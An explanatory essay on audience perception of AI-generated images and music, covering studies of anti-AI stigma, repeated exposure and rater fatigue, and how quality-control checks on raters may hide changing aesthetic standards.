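People can dislike AI pictures and music without having seen or heard much of either. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) describes an experiment in which 201 people rated 40 images and liked an image less if they believed AI had made it. The belief may have lowered their liking, but people may also assume that a human made whatever they enjoy. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025), people with a better opinion of AI gave higher average ratings to 18 AI-generated songs, with a correlation of 0.37. Krea's attempt to remove the AI look makes sense as a response to stigma, although it could equally please people who were bored with glossy images.

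### Nobody has followed viewers of AI pictures

No published study appears to have had the same people rate a generator's pictures or music over several months to see whether they tired of its style. *Dual-pathway processing of AI-generated Chinese ink painting* acknowledges that it can't show how responses change with repetition, because each participant responded to each painting only once.

In the closest case, from *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), a single representative of a disability organization rated AI images on how well they represented the community, then rated some of them again six months later. Agreement between the two sets of scores was 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several scores fell because the rater had noticed errors such as an implausible guide dog or a misplaced cane. This looks like closer scrutiny,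 and the ratings did not measure beauty.

Studies of human-made work show that repeated exposure can raise or lower a work's appeal. In *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings*, people gave artworks from an earlier session an average liking rating of 3.4, compared with 3.2 for new ones. *Ex2Vec* (2023) reports that the chance of streaming service users playing a track from a new album rose over the first exposures and then fell. For classic rock, it fell from the start. These results concern repetition of the same work, whereas someone who tires of a house style tires of new works that resemble old ones.

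The rating task itself may affect how raters' standards change. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* points out that liking tends to rise when people first look at pictures and judge them later, but ratings tend to fall when people judge the same pictures repeatedly. Rating a generator's output is closer to repeated judging, so paid raters might tire of a style sooner than the generator's users do.

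Ordinary quality control can also remove evidence that raters' standards change. *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a collection of aesthetic ratings, showed some items twice and flagged people whose two scores differed unusually widely. It dropped 16 of 145 raters based on this and other checks. Repeating items is a sensible way to catch careless clicking, but a person who had grown tired of a picture would fail the same test. If companies kept those ratings, with the date and order of each, researchers could look for boredom in existing data.
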